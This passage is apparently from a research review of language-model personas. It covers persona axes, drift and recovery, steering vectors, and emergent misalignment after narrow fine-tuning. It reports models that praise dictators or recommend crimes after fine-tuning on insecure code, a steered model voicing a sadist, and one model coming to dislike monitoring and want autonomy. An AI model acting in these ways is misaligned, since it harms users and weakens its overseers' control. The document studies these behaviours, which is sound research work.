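A fixed floor also assumes that positions on the axis mean the same thing in every language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two independent English versions had a similarity of 0.969. In all 30 other languages, the default assistant was already below the English floor before any drift, so enforcing that floor would alter its normal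 state. A low position on the English axis can therefore result from either drift or the language of the response.

### The persona-region hypothesis

Beckmann and Butlin hypothesise that the space of personas has a few stable regions, which are basins of attraction. A region counts as a persona only if it also produces a coherent character across unrelated subjects. A model can play many roles that have no region of their own, such as Charles Darwin. They regard these roles as shallow performances on top of a deeper persona.

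Beckmann and Butlin suggest three regions. They are most confident about the assistant region, because post-training concentrates the model there and moving it out takes conversational pressure. For an "evil" region, they cite evidence that models fine-tuned on quite different narrow data become misaligned in similar directions, and *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* found that a harmful persona can be hard to dislodge. The third candidate is "Aura", the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the conscious being that some users believe they have awakened in a chatbot. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a user's questions about inner experience gradually led Qwen to a similar persona, and its activations then stayed within a range far from the assistant end. Beckmann and Butlin also cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on 600 short exchanges claiming consciousness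 made a model dislike monitoring and want autonomy, although the training had covered neither.

Most of this evidence would look the same if behaviour varied along a continuum. A ball in a bowl rolls back after a small push and a ball on a flat table does not, but both stay still until pushed. The need for pressure therefore does not show that the assistant is in a basin. Aura's hovering does not show that it is in one either, because the user kept asking the same kind of question and the model kept giving the same kind of answer. A test for a basin would displace the model, remove the pressure and measure where it goes. The hard-to-dislodge "evil" persona comes closest to such a test, but the experiments with contrary examples showed that high starting odds can produce the same resistance without a basin.

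### How a persona carries over between replies

Any stickiness must come from how the model uses earlier text, since a language model keeps no memory beyond the text it has processed. For each token, every attention layer computes keys, which work like index entries, and values, which hold the content, and the program stores both. When the model processes a later token, it computes queries, compares them with the stored keys and brings in the values whose keys match best. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens), each carrying 128 numbers. If the model was far from the assistant end while it wrote an earlier reply, the stored keys and values reflect this and can influence the next reply.

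Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had adopted the persona Aura and, without changing the text, shifted the stored keys and values by about 15% towards the assistant. They edited only layers 32 to 47, and only the tokens the model had written. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "language model" in 10 of 10 trials with the edit and a "ghost in the machine" in 10 of 10 without it. They also asked 12 other questions, ten times each, and had a judge score the answers from 0 for the assistant to 9 for Aura. The edit lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1.

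The text was the same in both conditions, so the model could not have been relying on the wording of its earlier replies alone. The edit completely changed the name the model gave itself but only partly changed its other answers. The experiment covers one conversation with one model, and Beckmann and Butlin describe it as preliminary.

The result also doesn't mean that the model has a hidden memory. Unless someone edits the stored activations, they depend only on the text and the model's weights. A server that lost them could rebuild nearly identical ones by processing the transcript again, and deleting the text removes them too.

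In a related experiment, Beckmann and Butlin capped the model only while it was writing. Its replies stayed near the assistant end, but its position while reading the user's messages was almost the same as without the cap. They infer that the model uses the axis to represent the user during those messages and returns to its persona when it starts to write. If so, a model re-enters a persona region with each reply, partly by drawing on its earlier replies, rather than staying there for the whole conversation.

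### What happens when the pressure stops

In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, the opening message told Qwen to be a broker of inside information, and the model moved far from the assistant end and answered unethical questions. Later requests for ordinary explanations gradually brought it back to the assistant's range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of an attractor around the assistant. But requests for explanations push a model towards the assistant anyway, so the return does not show that Qwen would have come back without them. The split over the passport is some evidence for a mixture in the text, since the model sometimes refused and sometimes did not from the same point in the conversation.

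*Model vs. User* (2026), which tracked the values that models expressed over several turns, gives a clearer case of spontaneous return. In one condition, the researchers pushed a model towards power and away from universalism, the value it favoured by default. With one prompting method, the model moved towards power for three or four turns, then turned back. By turn 7 it favoured universalism again, even though its earlier replies in favour of power were still in the prompt. A basin around the default values would produce this pattern. However, a more elaborate prompt kept the model favouring power throughout, and two steering methods gave results in between.

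Other displacements last, especially when the text that caused them stays in the prompt. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, had a simulated user insist on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then withdraw the claim. The measure was the probability that the model still gave to the wrong answer, minus the probability it gave in a clean conversation:

Δ = p(wrong | after recovery) − p(wrong | clean)

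For Mistral-7B on one set of questions, Δ was still 0.659 after the user had asked the model to ignore the earlier pressure. Across 14 combinations of model and question set, retractions, system instructions and self-checks each restored clean behaviour in only 2 or 3. The strict criterion required an average Δ within 0.025 of zero and near-normal accuracy and confidence, so many of the failures were partial recoveries. A neutral summary of the conversation restored clean behaviour in 11 of the 14, and removing the history restored it in all 14.

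Removal is almost certain to succeed, because a model with no other memory must behave normally once the prompt is normal again. The failure of retraction is more informative because it shows that a user's claim can keep much of its influence after the user takes it back. This looks like stickiness, but it may only mean that the model still treats the old text as evidence. When Shnaidman left the history in place and added reliable evidence for the right answer, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%, which suggests that the model was not stuck in a deep basin.

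*ContextEcho* also found that inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens after the long coding session largely restored the assistant's usual tone in all 23 models tested. Compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a session with a shorter version, did not reliably restore it. Shortening the history therefore helps less if the remaining text still has the drifted tone.

The amount of retained text also mattered in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, in which GPT-4o-mini repeatedly extended its own text for 30 steps. When the program kept only the last 12,000 characters, a 400-token insertion moved the loop out of its original cluster and left it outside at the end in about 36% of runs. The loop stayed in the cluster it had moved to in only about 16% of runs. With the full history, lasting departures reached 75% to 80% once the insertion was about 1,500 tokens long.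 Because the text the program kept affected how easily the same model could be moved permanently, some of the stickiness comes from the transcript rather than the model's internal space.

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how strongly a behaviour persists across a conversation. They labelled each reply by whether the behaviour was present, estimated the probability that the model would stay in each of the two states from one turn to the next, and added the two probabilities. If the previous turn has no influence, the sum is 1. The average was 1.31, with about 1.6 for refusal and 1.1 for false answers to factual questions. In their two-state model, the influence of a turn is multiplied at each step by the sum minus 1, so about 3% remains after three turns for the average, and about 11% after four turns for refusal. This is a mild tendency to continue,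 weaker than the paper's title and its phrase "geometric trap" suggest.

Even these numbers may be too high. Simhi and colleagues ordered the questions so that neighbouring ones were similar, and a model that refuses one question about explosives will probably refuse the next one too, even without the conversation history. Shuffling the questions weakened the effect. They attribute this to the loss of a coherent topic, but shuffling would also weaken the effect if much of the persistence came from the similarity of neighbouring questions. Asking the same questions in the same order, each in a new conversation, would distinguish between the two explanations.

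### Immediate entry and gradual drift

The Assistant Axis reduces a persona to one number. A sparse autoencoder gives more detail by splitting activations into many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used one to compare Gemma-3-4B as the default assistant, as four assigned characters and as a storyteller. They found features that separate a detached assistant from a speaker immersed in a part, and named the immersed state Immersive Simulation Mode. When they suppressed these features, the model sounded like an assistant trying to play a character.

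One of the features behaved much like a switch. It was active in 7.7% of the assistant's responses, 91% to 100% of each character's responses and all the stories users requested. When it was active, its strength was similar in every setting. Another feature was less clear-cut. It was active in 45% of responses by Jane, an English teacher who talks rather like the assistant, and in at least 97% of those by a janitor, a robot and a dog. This type of autoencoder creates some of the sharpness, because it sets a feature to exactly zero whenever it falls below a threshold. Danilov and colleagues say the mode may be graded.

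The default assistant sometimes entered this state without any request for role-play, most often when the user expressed stress or anger. Danilov and colleagues ran ten-turn conversations from 12 emotional and 12 neutral opening messages, with another model playing the user. In the emotional conversations, Gemma's feature was high from the first reply and stayed at around 72% of its average level in role-play. The corresponding feature in Llama-3.1-8B started at zero, climbed to the role-play level by the fourth turn and then levelled off. Both features stayed near zero in the neutral conversations.

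The experiment does not establish that Gemma switches and Llama blends. The researchers chose the emotional messages because they already activated the feature in Gemma, so its immediate entry was largely a result of that choice. Across the whole set of assistant responses, the feature was active only 4.3% of the time. Llama's gradual climb is an average over 12 conversations, so it could come from sudden switches at different turns. Curves for single conversations would show whether it does. The internal state also did not determine the behaviour, since Llama kept repeating safety refusals in three of the emotional conversations.

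The same study offers better evidence for blending, since the characters share many of the assistant's features. Features that produce typical assistant habits, such as reassuring the user, were active on average in 82% of the assistant's responses and 57% of the characters'. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of responses by the assistant and by each of the four characters, but almost never in stories. An assigned character in these models is therefore largely the assistant with other features added, so even if a model entered the immersed state abruptly, it would not be replacing one complete persona with another.

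### Where conversations settle

If personas have basins, conversations left to run should settle into them. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that the difference between a model and a reference model fluctuated around a limited level over a conversation instead of growing steadily. The paper describes this with a simple recurrence, in which the next difference equals the current one plus a systematic change that depends on its size, plus noise, minus the effect of any reminders. For example, if the systematic change closes half the gap to a resting level of 4, a difference of 10 falls to 7, then 5.5, then 4.75. This recurrence describes a single basin, and the model can be at any distance from its centre, so a basin can exist in a continuum without dividing it into modes.

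Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations began in a shared region and moved towards a region characteristic of that model. They measured these regions using embeddings of the replies, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning and style, rather than the models' activations. Their separation score is the mean squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own final replies. Eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separate basins.

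That threshold is too low. The mean squared distance between two sets of points equals the spread of one, plus the spread of the other, plus the squared distance between their centres. The score for model A with neighbour B is therefore

S = 1 + [W(B) + ‖μ(A) − μ(B)‖²] / W(A),

where W is the spread and μ the centre. It can never be below 1, and two models with identical sets of replies would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than that. Their other checks are more persuasive: repeated runs with different random seeds ended in comparable regions, and models separated in a similar way when they had neutral roles instead of opposing sides.

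When different models debated each other, some also had more influence than others. Claude Haiku changed little and drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. In 2025, Anthropic reported the best-known case of settling. Over 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended in near-wordless symbols, a state Anthropic called "spiritual bliss".

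These endpoints are good evidence that a model's conversations tend to finish in particular places. But most of them distinguish one model from another, and a single endpoint per model is little evidence of whether that model has several personas. Ko and Geiping mention other work that found distinct clusters within one model, DeepSeek-V3, and could predict from the opening of a conversation which cluster it would end up in. That is closer to the evidence needed to support the persona-region hypothesis, but the endpoint would also depend on the opening if the transcript mostly determined the model's behaviour.

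## Steering towards and between personas

In a long conversation, the messages determine how the model's persona shifts. Steering gives a researcher more control, because they can set the activations at a chosen point between two personas and read the output. Output at the midpoint should be muddled or one-sided if personas are separate modes, and sensible if they form a continuum. Researchers have seen both results, depending on which personas they combine and the path they take between them.

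### Extracting a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the standard method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). From a description of a trait, such as "evil", a second language model writes five pairs of opposed system prompts, 40 questions likely to bring out the trait, and a scoring guide. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the researcher keeps the other half for testing. A judging model scores the answers from 0 to 100, and the researcher drops those that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour. The researcher then averages the activations at one layer over the tokens of each remaining answer. The persona vector v is the difference between the means of these averages for the two kinds of answer.

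Steering then adds αv to the activations at that layer, where α is the strength, and a negative α suppresses the trait. Because activations are much larger in some models than in others, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* rescales the vector:

h ← h + c·μ·v/‖v‖

Here μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, so c = 0.05 adds a vector one twentieth as long as a typical activation.

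The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer where it is applied. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, steered Qwen2.5-7B with a "careless" vector at a fixed strength. The average carelessness score was 84.4 at layer 20, but only 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25. A weak response to steering may therefore mean that the researcher picked the wrong layer, rather than that the trait is hard to induce in the model.

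The method does not show whether models switch between discrete modes or blend them continuously. The filter keeps only answers that clearly fit one prompt or the other, so the vector connects the averages of two extremes. We can draw a line between any two averages, whether or not the points between them correspond to coherent behaviour.

### Adding traits together

Feng and colleagues extracted a vector for each end of each of the Big Five, the five dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality. The table gives average scores for six of the ten vectors.

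| Vector | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Inventiveness rises fairly steadily. Dependability has no room to rise, and self-interest hardly changes, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. Carelessness looks most like a switch. If we treat its scores as probabilities, the log-odds rise by 1.4, 5.2 and 1.6 over the three steps, so even the S-shaped curve from the experiments with examples would fit it badly. But four steering strengths are too few to show how abrupt the jump is, and the averages do not show whether individual responses were partly careless.

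The same vector raised carelessness by 81 points, but the rate of unsafe responses to harmful prompts rose only from 25.3% to 29.1%. We would expect a much larger rise if the vector had switched the model to a generally bad character, so this is some evidence that traits don't all change together.

Feng and colleagues tested vector addition by holding the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varying the strength of the compassionate one. With the outgoing vector alone, the model scored 85.0 for extraversion and 91.0 for agreeableness. Adding the compassionate vector at strength 1 raised agreeableness to 96.2, about the same as with the compassionate vector alone, while extraversion barely changed, at 85.6.

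If every response were either fully outgoing or fully compassionate, the two averages could add up to at most 100, but they add up to about 182. The model could in principle have shown whichever trait suited each question, but it is much more likely that many responses showed both. This was an easy test because the model was already very agreeable and the two traits often go together in people. A harder combination also worked. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

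Other attempts at combining traits have gone worse. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, trained a probe for each Big Five trait and used its weights as the steering vector. Each trait could be adjusted smoothly on its own. They then tried to make Llama-3-8B outgoing, anxious and disagreeable at once. The trait scores below run from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, and a large increase usually means the text is getting worse.

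| Condition | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.1 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The separately trained vectors damaged the text and barely changed the personality. Hoppe and colleagues attribute this to the vectors acting at different layers. The first vector changes the activations that reach the second, whose probe was trained only on unsteered activations. Some vectors, such as those for extraversion and openness, also pointed in similar directions, so moving one slider partly moved another. To fix this, they trained each new probe on activations that the earlier vectors had shifted by random amounts.

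Since the same model reached the target with differently trained vectors, the interference is not evidence that the model lacks an outgoing, anxious and disagreeable character. But perplexity still rose by 46%, and the scores come from self-descriptions of under 15 words, which reveal little about how the character would behave.

Whole characters can also combine. Pai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BILLY*, averaged the vectors of an environmentalist and a creative professional, then asked the model to redesign a hospital. The model produced community gardens with the environmentalist vector alone, and a "Bioluminous Biome" of radiant forests with the creative one. With the average, it produced "Fractal Forests", with gardens growing inside glass domes. This is one selected example, but it blends one character's ideas with the other's style in a single response.

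The averaged vector moved the activations less far along the creative direction than the creative vector did alone, but its responses scored higher for originality, so the result was not simply half of each persona. Pai and colleagues suggest that the environmentalist persona provides substance for the creative professional persona to rework.

### Halfway between a pediatrician and a trial lawyer

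Those combinations did not force the model to choose between incompatible actions. *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) tested some combinations that did, including a pediatrician who avoids conflict and a trial lawyer who enjoys it. Asked how to respond when a colleague criticises your work in front of others, the pediatrician asks to talk after the meeting, and the lawyer rebuts the criticism on the spot. Halfway along the straight line between the two personas' vectors, the model wrote, "I would both appreciate and challenge the criticism," and went on to contradict itself.

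Outgoing and compassionate behaviour can coexist because the traits mostly affect different things, roughly how much someone talks and how much they care about others. The environmentalist and the creative professional also contribute different things to the reply. But the pediatrician and the lawyer give opposite answers to the same question, and averaging two opposite plans need not produce a plan for a compromise. The average may just leave both characters' next words fairly likely throughout the reply, so that the model starts a sentence as one and finishes it as the other. The text nearer the pediatrician's end fits this explanation, since the model begins to push back, breaks off and suggests a more constructive discussion.

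Xu and colleagues argue that the problem comes from moving activations in a straight line. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about 2,000 personas, a mixture of everyday descriptions and literary characters, and asked each persona 40 questions. For each persona, they averaged the activations over the questions and subtracted the no-persona baseline to get one point. Using two statistical methods, they estimated that the points vary in about 15 to 23 independent ways, depending on the model and layer. They also concluded that the points lie on a curved surface.

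A straight line between two points on a curved surface can leave the surface. The straight line from Lisbon to Tokyo runs through the Earth, so someone who wants to stop in a city halfway has to travel along the ground. The shortest route along a surface is called a geodesic. To approximate one, Xu and colleagues linked each persona to its roughly 100 nearest neighbours, counting a link as longer if it ran in a direction in which nearby personas rarely differ. They then found the shortest chain of links between the two characters, smoothed it into a curve, and steered the model to points along the curve.

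Halfway along this path, the model in the pediatrician–lawyer example took a recognisable middle position, saying it would calmly acknowledge the valid points and ask for a follow-up meeting to present its evidence. The next table covers the 50 pairs for which the two paths differ most. Coherence here is the average similarity in meaning between a persona's replies over at least 20 turns of dialogue.

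| Position between the two characters | Coherence, straight path | Coherence, curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| One quarter | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Halfway | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Three quarters | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| End | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Human raters agreed, giving the curved path 3.91 out of 5 for these pairs and the straight path 3.18 when asked whether the speaker seemed like a coherent, real person. For pairs whose two paths nearly coincide, the ratings were 3.72 for the curved path and 3.65 for the straight path.

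Xu and colleagues found that coherence drops along the straight path between two characters, but that another path between the same characters has coherent intermediates. The drop, which would have looked like a gap between two modes if they had tested only the straight path, therefore came from the choice of path. This is some of the best evidence for a continuum of personas.

Without smoothing, the curved path is a chain of recorded personas. Smoothing it did not lower coherence in any of the three models and made the traits change more steadily in all three, so the positions between recorded personas seem to work too. This counts a little against the view that modes are discrete and the path just passes through a series of other characters, such as a tactful manager. With 2,000 personas on the map, that view also has the same weakness as treating every compromise between two advisers as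 a third adviser.

The measurements have weaknesses. The coherence score is higher when replies are similar, so a bland character would score well. Much also depends on judgement about what counts as a contradiction. In a second example, halfway between a cautious accountant and an impulsive artist on the straight path, the model said it would make a spreadsheet about a job offer, feel excited and stay up all night going back and forth. Xu and colleagues call this an internal contradiction, but many people behave that way.

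Big Five scores also don't change entirely smoothly along the curved path. In Llama-3.1-8B, 69% of the changes from one point to the next were in the right direction, compared with 52% on the straight path, which is about chance. Some of the errors may be noise, since neighbouring points are close together.

The map reflects similarity in behaviour only roughly. Xu and colleagues tested it on sets of three personas, in which either the second or the third behaved much more like the first than the other did. In Llama, distance along the surface identified the more similar persona 68% of the time, compared with 62% for straight-line distance and 50% for guessing. The map could also hide gaps. Every persona has nearest neighbours, however distant, so the procedure can draw a path across empty space. The text that the model writes along the path is therefore better evidence for a continuum than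 the shape of the map.

### A small push and a villain's voice

A small amount of steering can also change the whole character of a response. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, recorded which one it chose, and turned the choices into a score for each task. They trained a probe to predict these scores from the model's activations and used the probe's weights as a preference vector. Adding this vector to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's could raise the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%. This required steering strengths of no more than 6% of the typical activation length.

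The vector came from the default assistant's choices, but steering with it also controlled the choices of all six prompted personas, including a sadistic one. The sadist's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, yet the assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. Personas with opposed values therefore seem to share part of an internal scale for how much they like a task, which would be surprising if each were a self-contained mode.

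The sharing has limits. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned a much larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, to adopt a sadistic persona, probes hardly transferred between that persona and the default assistant. Steering with the preference vector also barely affected the larger model's choices.

In one example, Gemma was prompted to be a man who enjoys cruelty and asked what makes a meaningful life. Without steering, the model refused to play a sadist and recommended connection, growth and contribution. When steered with the preference vector at a strength of 0.05, it played the role, chuckling and praising betrayal, tears and screams.

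This pair of responses shows that a small internal change can accompany a complete change of voice, but not that the model switched. There is only one response at each strength and none at strengths in between, and the unsteered model might have played the villain if sampled again. The prompt had also already asked for a villain, so steering may only have shifted the odds between two likely characters. The vector did not make the model villainous by itself, since without a persona in the prompt the average evilness score stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale, at every strength.

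The averages leave the question open too. With the sadist in the prompt, the model's responses to questions with nothing to refuse averaged 3.14 for evilness without steering and 4.9 at a strength of 0.03. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, the 3.14 could again come from a mixture of refusals and fully evil responses, or from uniformly moderate ones. The refusal in the example slightly favours the mixture. Publishing the individual scores at several strengths between 0 and 0.05 would largely settle the question.

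### Very strong steering

Strong enough steering makes the text incoherent. When Gilg and colleagues applied the preference vector to every token, at most 4% of Gemma's responses were incoherent at strengths up to 0.05, but 11% were at 0.07 and 97% at 0.10. An addition of 10% can be large compared with the differences between activations for different texts, because those activations probably have a large part in common.

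Hoppe and colleagues give a similar explanation, that extreme steering moves the activations into a region the method never covered in training. The straight path between the pediatrician and the lawyer may fail for the same reason, even at ordinary strengths. Published curves can leave out such failures. Hoppe and colleagues excluded every setting that raised perplexity by more than 50%, so the smooth changes they report cover only the range in which the text stays fluent.

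A trait that steering can raise therefore tends to approach its maximum before the language breaks down. If a stable persona lay further along the direction, we might expect strong steering to make the model write fluently as that persona. The breakdown does not rule out such a persona, because steering pushes again at every token and could carry the model past it. A better test would stop steering partway through a reply and check whether the character persists, although the text already generated would also make the model more likely to stay in character.

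## Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Unlike prompting and steering, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and it can affect behaviour on subjects that the training data never mentioned. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model went on to praise dictators and recommend crimes in response to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. When the training data presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. This suggests that the effect depends partly on the apparent intent behind the code.

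A natural explanation is that the model took on the persona of someone who would secretly give a user bad code, though most of its answers were still not misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on 8 selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

### What a partial rate means

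An answer usually counts as misaligned if a judging model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence. A misalignment rate of 20% could therefore mean that the model answers as a villainous persona one time in five and as the ordinary assistant the rest of the time, or that all its answers have become somewhat worse and a fifth of them fall below the alignment cut-off.

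In Nadaf's results, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time after fine-tuning on bad advice, and its average alignment score was 34.0. Even if every misaligned answer had scored 0, the others would have averaged only about 47, whereas a normal assistant scores above 90 on such questions. A few incoherent answers may have lowered the average, but average coherence was 86, so they can't account for most of the gap. The model therefore wasn't simply switching between misaligned answers and its original behaviour.

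The answers could still form two clusters, with the bad cluster milder than the rate suggests. If bad answers averaged 25 and good ones 90, about 86% of answers would have to be bad to give an average of 34, and the 27.7% would include only the worst of them. Nadaf doesn't settle this, partly because the judge used only about ten different scores, so the rate at a cut-off of 30 depends mostly on how often the judge gave one particular score.

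Other work also suggests caution about the scores. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same responses and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the cut-off counted. The treatment of scores at the cut-off would hardly matter if nearly all scores were close to 0 or 100. But a judge can also create clusters by favouring extreme scores. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini put 81% of its scores at the two ends of the scale, compared with 39% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Two clusters in one judge's scores are therefore weak evidence for two behavioural modes.

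Low misalignment rates also need to be compared with a baseline. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but unusual data and still classified 5.9% of coherent answers as misaligned when the data expressed unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% when it was scatological.

Sampling several answers to each question shows whether the partial rate comes from differences between questions. If one question in five always got a harmful answer and the rest never did, taking the worst of ten answers to each question would leave the rate at 20%. If every answer instead had an independent 20% chance of being harmful, the rate would rise to 89%. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) took the worst of ten answers from six fine-tuned models in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, and the rate rose for all six, to between 65% and 97%. The same model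 therefore often gives both harmful and harmless answers to the same question. The rate also depends on the question, since Nadaf's model had a rate of zero on 25 of 83 groups of prompts and nearly one half on some others.

### How a constant shift changes only some answers

A model can change internally in the same way on every prompt and still misbehave only occasionally. Suppose fine-tuning moves the activations a fixed distance along one direction, which adds 3 to the log-odds of a misaligned answer to any question. The table shows the effect on three invented questions.

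| Question | Log-odds before | Misaligned before | Log-odds after | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I boil an egg? | −8 | 0.03% | −5 | 0.7% |
| I'm bored. What should I do? | −5 | 0.7% | −2 | 12% |
| What would you do as ruler of the world? | −3 | 5% | 0 | 50% |

The average rate of harmful answers rises from about 2% to 21%. The shift is present in every response, even harmless ones, but a harmless answer is still more likely on most questions. Nothing inside this model switches on before a harmful answer and off before a harmless one.

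Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found a similar difference between preferences and behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. They then measured the per-token probability each model gave to two prewritten answers, one aligned and one misaligned, to each of 50 questions. Compared with the original model, the medical and financial models shifted towards the misaligned answer on all 50 questions and the sports model on 49. But when the models wrote their own answers to 168 questions, only 27% to 35% were misaligned. The medical model had written all the prewritten answers, so part of the shift could be a preference for its style.

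Nadaf tested a constant shift by adding a fixed set of directions to the activations of a model that had never been fine-tuned on bad data. As the strength increased, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of responses remained coherent. A random vector of the same size had no such effect. Fewer than half of the responses were misaligned even at the highest of these strengths, although all of them received the same shift.

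A constant shift therefore explains how a gradual internal change can produce a mixture of answers. The same shift could also make the harmless answers more careless, and the low average in Nadaf's fine-tuned model suggests that something like this happened.

### Evidence for a persona

The best-known evidence that the shift involves a persona comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into 2.1 million features, and found the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each one to see which affected misalignment.

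The most effective feature was one that Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The rise in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. The team also rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, and references to a "bad boy" persona appeared in the written reasoning of some of these models.

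The feature did not behave like a switch, though. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in the training data and found that the feature's activity had already risen substantially at 5%, when measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. This resembles the constant-shift example, where the first additions to very low log-odds barely affect the rate.

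Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open-weight models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature that activates on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant raised misalignment to 62%. Their fine-tuning on bad advice had reached at most 35%. Only about a fifth of the features they selected caused misalignment when used for steering, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

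Nadaf looked for the persona before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected what the prompts said about the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four domains, including code, and reduced the differences in each to a four-dimensional subspace. The average overlap between the subspaces of different domains was 0.513 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

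Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random one left it at 27.5%. This is strong evidence that the fine-tuning used something already in the model. It is less clear that this was a separable persona, because the model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data. Its score for following that training fell from 0.902 to 0.000, so it had no narrow behaviour to generalise. Removing the subspace only after training eliminated about 36% of the misalignment. Either other parts of the model produce the rest, or removal is less effective at that stage.

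The training method can also determine whether the persona appears. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared full fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. On the same insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. They suggest that the persona is a shortcut for reducing the training error, and that a method with more capacity can reduce the error without it. Steering a model away from the persona during training doesn't always reduce misalignment. In a model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it raised misalignment from about 19% to 28%.

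### Do different datasets lead to the same place?

If fine-tuning on bad advice and fine-tuning on insecure code activate the same persona, they should move the model in similar directions. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that they do. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosine similarities in that work were mostly above 0.8, and then tests a wider range of data on two 32-billion-parameter models.

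| Model | Training data compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

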